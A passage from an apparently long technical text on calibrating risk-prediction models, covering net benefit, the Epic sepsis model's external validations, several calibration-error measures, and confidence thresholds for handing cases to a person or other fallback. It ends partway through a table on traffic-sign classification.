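The pattern follows from which default policy is better. When the threshold is below the event rate, treating everyone is better than treating no one, so a model can only help by identifying people to leave untreated. If it underestimates risk, it leaves out people who needed treatment. If it overestimates risk, it leaves out too few people, which loses some of the possible gain but is no worse than treating everyone. When the threshold is above the event rate, treating no one is the better default, and a model that overestimates risk can do harm by selecting people who should not have been treated.

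A model whose stated risks are too close to the average overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones. Suppose the event rate is 20%. At a treatment threshold of 10%, a patient with a stated risk of 8% may really have a risk of 4%, and it is right to leave that patient untreated. At a threshold of 50%, a patient with a stated risk of 55% may really have a risk of 70%, and it is right to treat that patient. Decisions based on the model reflect too few of the differences between patients, so their results move towards those of the better default policy but don't fall below them.

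Miscalibration did less damage when discrimination was good and when the threshold was close to the event rate. An overfitted model's calibration curve also crosses the diagonal at one point, where the stated risk is correct. With a calibration slope of 0.25 and an event rate of 20%, the curve crossed at a stated risk of 28%, so miscalibration would not have worsened the decisions of a doctor using that threshold.

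Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in a real model for men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes after the chemotherapy, but the operation doesn't help if the nodes contain only benign tissue. The model estimates the probability of benign tissue from five predictors, including the size of the remaining mass. They built it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom did. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the slope was 0.53, which means the stated probabilities were much too extreme.

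The model was harmful at thresholds up to 0.15, where it did worse than classifying everyone as benign, and from 0.65 to 0.90, where it did worse than classifying no one as benign. The upper range is probably more important because a false positive means that a patient keeps nodes containing cancer or a teratoma, so a surgeon would want a high probability of benign tissue before skipping the operation. Recalibration removed the harm at every threshold, but the correction was derived from and tested on the same 315 patients, which makes this an easy test.

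Van Calster and Vickers report that NICE Framingham, the cardiovascular model that overestimated risk in British patients, was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, a range that includes the traditional treatment threshold. These thresholds are well above the ten-year event rates of 8.7% in men and 6.6% in women. In a study of men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer, one risk calculator underestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below that rate, while another overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above it.

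This result also helps explain why false alarms were the main hazard of SMIRK, the prototype emergency brake. On most approaches, no pedestrian is in the car's path, so the braking threshold is far above the event rate. Unlike a driverless taxi, a car with SMIRK can leave the braking to the driver by default, and only false alarms can make the system worse than that default.

Hoessly recommends comparing a new model with the one already in use. Showing that the new model beats the default policies does not show that it improves on the old one. Van Calster and Vickers simulated an update that added a second predictor and raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79. Despite its better discrimination, the new model had a lower net benefit over part of the threshold range when it was miscalibrated and the old model was well calibrated. This happened even when the new model's risks were too close to the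 average, the only kind of miscalibration that never made a model worse than both default policies.

### Why moderate calibration rules out this harm

Van Calster and colleagues proved that a moderately calibrated model is never harmful on average, whatever the threshold. Hoessly gives a shorter version of the argument, which uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event. If s is the share of all patients whom the model flags, then

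net benefit = s × (PPV − t) / (1 − t).

This is positive, and the model beats treating no one, exactly when the PPV (the event rate among flagged patients) is above t. By similar algebra, the model beats treating everyone if the event rate among unflagged patients is below t. The harmful model in the table failed this second condition because 70 of its 650 unflagged patients (10.8%) had the disease. After recalibration, the figure was 10 of 350 (2.9%).

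Suppose a moderately calibrated model flags patients at a threshold of 10%, and the flagged patients have stated risks of 12%, 20% and 45%. The expected event rate in each group equals its stated risk. The PPV is the event rate among all flagged patients, a weighted average of the three, so it is at least 12% and above the threshold. Every unflagged patient has a stated risk below 10%, so the event rate among them is also below 10%. The model meets both conditions, and the same reasoning works for any threshold and any set of stated risks.

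Weaker forms of calibration do not protect against harm. The detector at dusk had perfect mean calibration but failed both conditions at its threshold of 30%, because a pedestrian was present in 2% of the scenes where the car braked and 48% of the scenes where it did not. Its net benefit over the 200 scenes was −0.20, compared with 0 for never braking. Van Calster and colleagues note that weak calibration does not rule out harm either.

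The guarantee applies to averages over many patients, so a small validation study can make a model look harmful by chance, or miss real harm. Hoessly adds that nobody can normally confirm moderate calibration from data, because many models give almost every patient a different risk. The guarantee also does not extend to subgroups, such as men and women, and it only sets a minimum for net benefit. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated a simulated model that had been harmful at some thresholds, the harm disappeared, but a model with the correct risk for every combination of predictors still had a higher net benefit.

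A single decision also requires less than moderate calibration. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among all versions of a model that rank patients in the same order, the one calibrated at the decision threshold has the highest net benefit. Errors elsewhere on the scale don't affect that decision. For example, a patient with a true risk of 40% and a stated risk of 60% should get a statin at either risk.

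Mishra and colleagues use this result to design recalibration methods that give more weight to patients near the threshold. These methods effectively use less data, so their corrections are less precise. A score corrected in this way could also mislead anyone who reused it for a decision with a different threshold. A model that serves many users who weigh errors differently needs to be calibrated across the whole range of predicted risks, so some calibration measures average the loss over all possible decisions.

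### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software for many American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The software calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found poor discrimination (AUROC 0.63) and poor calibration. At a cut-off of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

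The event rate was 12.1% among patients with an alert (843 of 6,971) and 5.4% among the rest (1,709 of 31,484). Under Hoessly's two conditions, acting on the alerts therefore beats both default policies only if the right risk threshold lies between 5.4% and 12.1%, so one true alert would have to be worth at least 7 false ones but no more than 17. Recalibration could help a hospital choose a better cut-off, but it could not improve the ranking of patients.

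Part of the dispute about this model concerned what counts as sepsis. Epic had reported better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A score calibrated for one definition will generally not be calibrated for another, so a hazard statement has to specify the event.

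Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. It outperformed the old version in all four. To compare the health systems, they found the cut-off in each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

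| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The cut-offs range from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected, or raise far more alerts. The cut-off for 60% sensitivity depends on how high septic patients score, which can differ between hospitals even if every score is a perfectly calibrated probability. The spread in cut-offs therefore does not measure how well the score is calibrated.

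For example, suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with sepsis. In each hospital, 40 of them are among 800 patients with a stated risk of 5%. The other 60 are among 150 patients with a stated risk of 40% in the first hospital, and among 400 patients with a stated risk of 15% in the second. The stated risks are perfectly calibrated in both hospitals, but the cut-off for 60% sensitivity is 40% in the first and only 15% in the second, because sepsis is harder to recognise there.

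Something similar may have happened in Michigan. Only 39% of its sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that sepsis beginning later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. They also plotted calibration for each health system in the paper's supplement, but the main text includes no slope, intercept or conclusion about calibration.

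The table allows a rough check. If the scores were calibrated percentages, the PPV would be at least as high as the cut-off, by the argument about weighted averages. It is lower in all four systems, slightly in Michigan (13% against 14%) and clearly at MetroHealth (20% against 35%), so the scores would be too high if read as percentages. The check is only rough because patients had many chances to cross the cut-off during a stay. The study also excluded septic patients who became ill in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of cases depending on the system.

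According to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not an absolute probability. They tested the model without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, and the PPV was 14.5% at the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. A hospital that had decided to act at a risk of 25% therefore could not just enter 25 as the cut-off. It would first have to measure which score corresponds to that risk among its own patients.

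### False alerts from low prevalence and from miscalibration

At a PPV of 14.5%, there are about six false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of sepsis, which occurred in 3.3% of stays. Low prevalence explains why most alerts are false, but not why the PPV is below the stated risk. It is lower because the score is not a calibrated probability. A calibrated probability already accounts for prevalence, so patients with a calibrated risk of 25% or more have an event rate of at least 25% however rare the disease is.

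Miscalibration, for its part, cannot explain the low PPVs in the comparison of four health systems. The researchers fixed the sensitivity at 60%, and recalibrating a score does not change the order of the patients. The same people would have been above the cut-off under any calibration. Only prevalence and discrimination affect the PPV in such a comparison, and a simple formula separates the two:

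odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate).

The last factor reflects how well the model separates septic patients from the rest at that cut-off. Michigan's model had the weakest discrimination of the four, with a factor of about 3.5. The factor was about 14 at MetroHealth, so an alert there was much more informative, but the PPV was still only 20%, mainly because so few patients had sepsis. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, the same factor would have given a PPV of about 48%.

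Epic's sepsis model for children is an extreme case. *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* (TechTarget, 2026) reports on a study of 166,943 emergency visits by children in New York, of which only 189, about 1 in 900, involved sepsis. The PPV was 3%, so 97 of every 100 alerts were false, even though an alert raised the probability of sepsis more than twentyfold.

A low PPV alone is not a reason to switch a model off. If missing a case of sepsis is 20 times as bad as a needless examination, the right threshold is just under 5%, and a PPV of 14.5% is well above it. This calculation assumes that every false alert does the same harm, but staff may respond less to alerts as false ones accumulate.

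The answer also depends on what counts as one alert. The figures above count each patient once, but the software makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. The median patient had 93 predictions in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted each prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that count, staff would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case. Tuttle and colleagues, using an 8-hour window, found a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Lower prevalence again explains part of this drop in PPV, since sepsis in the next few hours is rarer than sepsis at any time during the stay.

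Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by silencing further ones for some hours after the first. In the four health systems, an 8-hour silence substantially cut the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low. Tuttle and colleagues found that the silence also reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

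Even a true alert may come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports on the model's first version in two Houston emergency departments, with 145,885 encounters and 7,183 alerts. The PPV was 7.6% if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% if it could occur at any time during the encounter. The higher figure includes 2,253 true positives, but in half of them sepsis had begun before the alert. Net benefit gives every true positive the full value of timely treatment. If the late alerts have no value, the useful share of all alerts falls from 31% to about 16%.

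## Calibration scores and what they hide

Net benefit depends on a threshold, and developers often don't know which thresholds their users will apply. Many developers therefore report a single number for a model's overall calibration, usually the expected calibration error (ECE). Models with the same ECE can behave very differently at the threshold where a system acts.

### Expected calibration error

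Analysts compute ECE from test cases with known outcomes:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width.
2. Put each prediction into the bin that contains its stated probability.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, ignoring the sign.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

As a formula,

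ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |o_m − c_m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total, o_m is the observed frequency and c_m is the average stated probability. An ECE of 0.05 means that the gap is 5 percentage points on average.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conventions for measuring calibration. For a yes-or-no event, analysts usually bin predictions by the stated probability of the event. For classifiers with many classes, they bin predictions by the model's confidence in its chosen answer and compare that confidence with the share of correct answers. The second convention puts a patient with a 2% risk and a patient with a 98% risk in the same bin, because the model is 98% confident about both. Errors at the two ends of the risk scale can then cancel out.

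Suppose that three models each answer 1,000 questions.

- Model A gives 90% confidence every time and is right 850 times.
- Model B gives 80% confidence on 900 questions and is right on 720 of them. On the other 100, it gives 99% confidence and is right on 49.
- Model C gives 80% confidence every time and is right 850 times.

All three models have an ECE of 0.05. For A and C, the ECE is the difference between 85% and the stated confidence. Model B has no gap on 900 questions and a gap of 0.50 on the other 100, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05.

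Suppose a system acts on a model's answer without asking a person if the confidence is at least 95%, and otherwise asks. With Model A or Model C, it always asks, but with Model B, it acts 100 times and is wrong 51 times.

### Scores that give large gaps more weight

Model B stands out on several other common scores.

| Score (lower is better) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
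| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.194 | 0.130 |
| Log score | 0.435 | 0.686 | 0.431 |

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ_m (n_m / N) × (o_m − c_m)² ).

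It is always at least as large as the ECE and at most as large as the maximum.

Maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, suits safety work in principle because it doesn't average away a dangerous region. But it is very sensitive to chance when bins hold few cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of the two cases in a bin, there is a 19% chance that at least one answer is wrong, which produces a gap of at least 0.40. Analysts who use this measure therefore need a minimum number of cases per bin.

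The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

If the cases are grouped by stated probability, the score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k / N) × (p_k − o_k)² + Σ_k (n_k / N) × o_k × (1 − o_k).

The first part of the Brier score is the squared RMS calibration error. The second, often called refinement, is small when the model sorts cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens. If a model is calibrated, sharper predictions give it a lower Brier score. Calibration error accounts for 0.0025 of Model A's score of 0.130, or about 2%, and refinement accounts for the other 0.1275.

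Good refinement can outweigh poor calibration in the Brier score. Of the 1,000 patients in the first section, 100 had a disease. Giving everyone the base rate of 10% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.090. Halving the informed model's predictions gives every patient half of their group's true risk, but the score is still better, at 0.073.

The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum, and one at 99.99% adds 9.2. A wrong answer at 100% makes the score infinite, whereas no single case can add more than 1 to the Brier sum. Of these measures, the log score therefore penalizes extreme overconfidence most heavily. Model B's 51 confident errors make up about a third of its log score. A score is "proper" if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true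 probability. Every proper score, including the log score, splits into calibration and refinement.

### Brier score and general capability

Refinement depends heavily on how often a model is right, which explains why the Brier score tracks accuracy much more closely than RMS calibration error does. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigated whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure general capability. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image classifiers tested on ImageNet photographs, the correlations with accuracy were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

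A developer could present a better Brier score as progress on calibration when the new model is only more accurate. Suppose an old model gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, and its successor gives 99% confidence and is right 93% of the time. The Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.069, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 6 points. A system that acts without human review when confidence is at least 95% would never have acted on the old model's answers, but it would act on all of the new model's answers and make 70 errors per 1,000 questions.

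Ren and colleagues think the Brier score is still suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Rescaling a model's probabilities leaves refinement unchanged as long as different values stay different, so any change in the score comes from calibration.

RMS calibration error has a low correlation with accuracy, which means only that greater capability does not automatically improve it. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality, so it doesn't make RMS calibration error a good safety metric. The Brier score has a high correlation with accuracy but is still relevant to safety, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually cause fewer accidents in the same job. But anyone who claims that calibration has improved from one model to the next should report the two parts of the Brier score separately. This advice follows from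 the formula, so it still applies even though the chat models in that study are long out of date.

### Why measured ECE depends on the bins

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half of the predictions in the top bin have 91% confidence and come true 99% of the time, and the other half have 99% confidence and come true 91% of the time. The bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 95%, so there is no gap between them.

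Narrower bins would separate these predictions, but each bin would hold fewer cases, so the observed frequencies would vary more by chance. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, these chance differences add up instead of canceling. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of 0. If it is tested on 1,000 cases, with all confidences close to 80%, its measured ECE will average about 0.03 with ten bins of 100 cases and about 0.10 with 100 bins of ten.

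In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how large this problem is with realistic models. They took the predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers and used another model to learn how often the event occurred at each stated probability. They treated these learned frequencies as the truth and drew new outcomes from them, so they knew each classifier's exact calibration error. The median ECE was only 0.012. Most methods that estimate the true frequencies and measure the gaps on the same cases, as binning does, overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the trials.

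V-ECE estimates expected calibration error (ECE) without bins. The analyst divides the test cases into five parts, fits a recalibration model on four of them, and applies it to the fifth. For each case in the fifth part, the analyst records y − p if the recalibration model would raise the stated probability and p − y if it would lower it, where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the recorded numbers to get the estimate. If the recalibration model always picks the right direction, the expected average equals the ECE. Wrong directions lower the expected average, so V-ECE can exceed the true ECE only by chance. In the median trial on yes-or-no classifiers, V-ECE recovered 84% of the true ECE.

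V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error, which is a problem for a safety test. If the limit is an ECE of 0.02, V-ECE will pass some models that exceed it, while ordinary binning will fail some that meet it. Binning is also more accurate than its reputation suggests. With fifteen bins of equal numbers of cases, it was about as accurate as the standard version of V-ECE on binary classifiers.

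### Tiny changes and large jumps

Even the true ECE, with no sampling error, can jump when the predictions hardly change. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A model that gives 50% to both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 49.9% to the first kind and 50.1% to the second, the observed frequencies for those two predictions are 0% and 100%, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499.

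With equal-width bins, the measured ECE switches between 0.499 and 0 as the analyst adds one bin at a time. An even number of bins has a boundary at 50%, which separates the two values. With an odd number, both values fall into the middle bin and their errors cancel.

The two versions of the model are equivalent for almost all users. Only someone with a decision threshold between 49.9% and 50.1% could act differently, and that person would make perfect decisions with the version that has the very high ECE.

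Smooth calibration error avoids the jump. ECE is the largest average of w(p) × (y − p) that an analyst can get by choosing a weight w(p) between −1 and 1 for each stated probability p. In the example, the analyst would choose −1 for 49.9% and +1 for 50.1%. Smooth calibration error uses the same formula, but the weight cannot change by more than the probability does, so nearby predictions must have almost the same weight. The changed model then has an error of about 0.0005.

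### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

Model A is overconfident and Model C is underconfident, but their ECE, RMS error and Brier score are identical. Keeping the signs of the gaps does not always fix this. If the bins use the probability of an event, the weighted sum of the signed gaps is just the overall event rate minus the average stated risk, so it measures only mean calibration, the weakest of the four levels. Sumler and colleagues tested a model that flags sensitive online comments. Its signed score was close to perfect at −0.005, but its ECE was 0.046. Its lowest probabilities were too low and its highest were too high, and these errors cancelled in the signed score.

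Berta and colleagues avoid the cancellation by defining the direction of each gap relative to the answer that the model favours. They average the gaps over the predictions where this answer is less likely than stated (overconfidence), and separately over those where it is more likely (underconfidence). The two parts add up exactly to the ECE. Model C has 0.05 of underconfidence, while Models A and B both have 0.05 of overconfidence, so this split still doesn't distinguish A from B.

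For hazards, it is more useful to split the ECE by whether the predicted risk of the named event is too low or too high than by overconfidence and underconfidence. The pedestrian detector at dusk had perfect mean calibration but an ECE of 0.38, made up of 0.19 from overconfidence (the missed pedestrians) and 0.19 from underconfidence (the posters). These parts matched the two hazards only because the detector favoured "no pedestrian" in every scene. If it had given the posters a 90% chance of being a pedestrian, that error would also have counted as overconfidence, even though it causes needless braking. The method behind V-ECE can also estimate the parts of the ECE that come from risks predicted too low and too high.

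Sumler and colleagues go further and penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. They borrow the idea from target tracking, where software estimates the position of a moving object from noisy measurements. A tracker that is too sure of its past estimates gives too little weight to new data and can lose the object. For a model that chooses between two classes, their entropic calibration difference (ECD) is the average of

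(c − r) × ln(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the confidence in the chosen answer and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ECD shows how much worse the log score is than the model's own probabilities would lead one to expect. Positive values indicate overconfidence and negative values underconfidence. The logarithm is 1.4 at 80% confidence, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so the same gap counts more at higher confidence. A single case can lower the sum by at most about 0.28, but there is no limit to how much it can raise it.

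This score differs for all three models: 0.11 for A, 0.23 for B and −0.07 for C. It also revealed a problem in a real model that detects hate speech in Portuguese sentences. The model's ECE was 0.08, which Sumler and colleagues consider good, but its ECD was 0.48. When the model gave a probability of at least 90%, that probability was on average 30 percentage points above the observed frequency. By comparison, a classifier of cat and dog photographs had an ECE of 0.02 and an ECD of 0.06.

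The ECD is a signed average, so positive and negative errors can cancel to give a score near zero, which Sumler and colleagues suggest indicates "safe" calibration. Suppose Model B were right on 98% of the 900 questions where it gives 80% confidence. Its ECD would fall from 0.23 to about 0.005, but the system would still act on the same 100 answers and be wrong 51 times. To be useful as a safety measure, the ECD has to be calculated separately for the range of confidence in which the system acts.

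### Limiting a score to the thresholds that matter

A proper score such as the Brier score is an average loss over many possible decisions. Suppose a user acts if the stated probability is above a threshold t, and the loss is t for a false positive and 1 − t for a false negative. With these losses, t is the right threshold. If the event doesn't happen, a prediction of p leads to a false positive at every threshold below p, and the losses over all these thresholds add up to p²/2. If the event does happen, there is a false negative at every threshold above p, and the losses add up to (1 − p)²/2. Both totals are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

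The Brier score weights all decision thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, but few real applications have users whose thresholds are spread that evenly. The right threshold for emergency braking may be a collision probability of about 1%, yet half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 50%. The log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a log score limited to the range that matters in a clinic. Doctors specify how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and the lowest and highest rates of disease they expect where the model will be used. The score is the average net benefit over that range of rates. The average is weighted evenly on the log-odds scale, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight on each side of 1 in 1,000. Predicted risks too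 high or too low to affect a decision within the range are set to the nearest limit, so errors beyond the limits do not affect the score.

The result is in units of true positives, so calibration and sharpness can be compared directly. Flores and colleagues used this method to examine predictions of death in hospital from a public set of intensive-care records. The AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients. Measured in true positives, the model's predictions were sharper for African American patients but also badly miscalibrated, while miscalibration had almost no effect for white patients. Only about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died, so the researchers present this as an illustration of the method and not as a finding about the model.

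Users of a restricted score must agree beforehand on how serious each kind of error is and on the range. Like recalibration aimed at one threshold, the score does not carry over to other uses. These limits matter less in safety work, because a hazard statement already specifies the action.

### From ECE to the cost of wrong decisions

ECE does limit how much harm miscalibration can do, and the proof is short. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees*, give a version of it for medical diagnosis. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. In this notation, the threshold from the previous section is

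t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Take a group of cases with stated risk p and observed event rate o. Miscalibration costs something only if p and o are on opposite sides of t. If p is below t and o is above it, the system fails to act when it should. Its expected cost per case is C_FN × o, while acting would have cost C_FP × (1 − o). The difference is

C_FN × o − C_FP × (1 − o) = (C_FP + C_FN) × (o − t).

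Since t lies between p and o, the distance o − t is no larger than the gap o − p. The same argument works if p is above t and o is below it. Averaging over all groups gives

excess cost per case ≤ (C_FP + C_FN) × ECE.

In the example with the three models, a threshold of 95% means that a wrong action is 19 times as bad as a missed chance to act correctly. The limit on excess loss is therefore (19 + 1) × 0.05 = 1 per question for every model. Model B comes close, at 0.92. Models A and C have no excess loss, because the system rightly leaves every question to a person.

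The limit is too loose to be useful for rare and severe errors. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path on 1 in 1,000 approaches, and hitting one is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Even an excellent-looking ECE of 0.001 guarantees only that the excess loss is at most equivalent to about 10 needless stops per approach, whereas braking on every approach would cause about 1.

Two crude detectors with this ECE show how widely the excess cost can vary within the limit. One gives a 0% risk on every approach, although the true rate is 0.1%. The car never brakes and hits every pedestrian whom nobody else saves, so the excess cost is about 9 needless stops per approach. The other gives 0.2% every time, which is above the threshold of about 0.01%, so the car always brakes. That is the best policy for a detector that cannot tell one approach from another, so the excess cost is 0. To guarantee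 an excess cost of at most 0.1 from ECE alone, the engineers would have to show that the ECE is below 0.00001.

### Calibration decision loss

A developer who doesn't know the users' payoffs could ask how much any user might lose by trusting the predictions. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of this, the calibration decision loss (CDL). Suppose a user chooses between actions whose payoffs range from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. The user treats each prediction as the true probability and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The loss for that decision is how much higher the expected payoff would have been if the user had known how often the event actually occurs at each predicted value. The CDL is the largest such loss over all possible decisions.

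CDL is 0 only for a perfectly calibrated model, and it always lies between two limits:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

For a choice between two actions, the upper limit follows from the loss formula, because neither error can lose the user more than 1 on this scale. The CDL can come close to both limits. At an ECE of 0.05, it can be as high as 0.10 or as low as about 0.0026. The high value occurs if a model always gives 50% to an event that happens 55% of the time, and the user bets on whether it will happen. A user who trusts the model sees no difference between the two bets, and one who bets against the event wins 45% of the time instead of 55%. The low value occurs if the predictions are spread evenly over the scale and each is 5 points too high. Whatever the user's threshold, only the few predictions just above it then lead to a wrong decision.

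CDL seems well suited to safety because it is a worst case, but it doesn't single out Model B.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess cost when acting alone from 95% | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Limit on that cost from ECE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CDL | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.063 |

The cautious Model C has the worst CDL and Model B has the best. Model C's worst case is a user with a threshold just above 80%, who never acts even though acting would be better, and so loses a little on all 1,000 questions. Model B's worst case is a user who acts at 99% confidence and loses a great deal on only 100 questions. CDL is a sensible measure for a public forecast with many unknown users. When the threshold and the stakes are known, the loss for that particular decision is more informative.

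### Measures that are both actionable and testable

Researchers call a calibration measure actionable if a low value guarantees that users lose little by trusting the predictions. They call it testable if its value on a sample of cases approaches its true value as the sample grows. A safety argument needs both, because the guarantee is useful only if someone can check that the value is low.

CDL is actionable but not testable. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Each exact value occurs only once in any sample, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and in hindsight the user would have done better to treat the outcome as certain. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample is, although the true value is 0. They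 prove that no measure can be both actionable and testable if users act on the exact predictions.

Earlier researchers had weakened one requirement or the other. Cutoff calibration error, for example, is easy to estimate, but its guarantee covers only losses that users could avoid by reinterpreting the predictions without changing their order. Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full guarantee and change how people use the predictions, by having them round before they act. Their measure is called soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), and its calculation has three main steps:

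1. Round each prediction at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with chances that keep the average unchanged.
2. Calculate approximately how much a user could lose by trusting the rounded predictions, ignoring gaps that the rounding itself could have caused.
3. Take the larger of this loss and 1/m. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and report the smallest result.

A fine grid makes the rounding error small but leaves few cases at each value, so the last step balances the two. Apart from a logarithmic factor, reducing SCDL's estimation error tenfold takes about 100 times as many cases. For binned ECE, the other practical measure that is actionable for users who round, it takes about 1,000 times as many. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can do much better than SCDL.

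The guarantee is still weak for severe hazards. With an SCDL of 0.05, users should round to multiples of 1/32, or about 3 percentage points, and could lose up to 0.16 on the scale from the worst payoff to the best. If the worst result is a death and the best is a journey without delay, a loss of 0.16 is unacceptable. The rounding is also too coarse for a low threshold. A car that should brake at a 1% risk would have to round a 2% risk to either 0% or 3.1%, and in 36% of such cases it would round to 0% and drive on. When the threshold is this low, engineers have to examine the predictions around it directly.

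## When low confidence should hand the case over

Model B in the last section was dangerous because its system did not refer cases to a person when the model's confidence was 95% or higher. Many safety designs have a similar rule, in which the system acts on the model's output when confidence is high and otherwise uses a fallback, such as slowing a car down or sending a scan to a radiologist.

This design can fail in two ways. In a confident error, the model is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold, so the fallback is never used. In a needless handover, the model is right but its confidence is below the threshold, so somebody repeats work the model did correctly. One needless handover rarely hurts anyone, but a radiologist who spends the morning on needless handovers has less time for the scans that the model got wrong.

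### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics*, studied this trade-off in image classifiers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define the two rates that describe it. For a threshold t,

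remaining error rate = (wrong answers with confidence of at least t) / (all inputs)

remaining accuracy rate = (right answers with confidence of at least t) / (all inputs).

Both rates are fractions of all inputs, including those that go to the fallback. In this invented example, a classifier reads 1,000 images of traffic signs and gives each answer one of four confidence levels. The last four columns show the results when the system acts only on answers at a given level or above.

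| Confidence | Images | Wrong | Share kept | Remaining error rate | Remaining accuracy rate | Error among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 200 | 8 | 70% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 1.4% |
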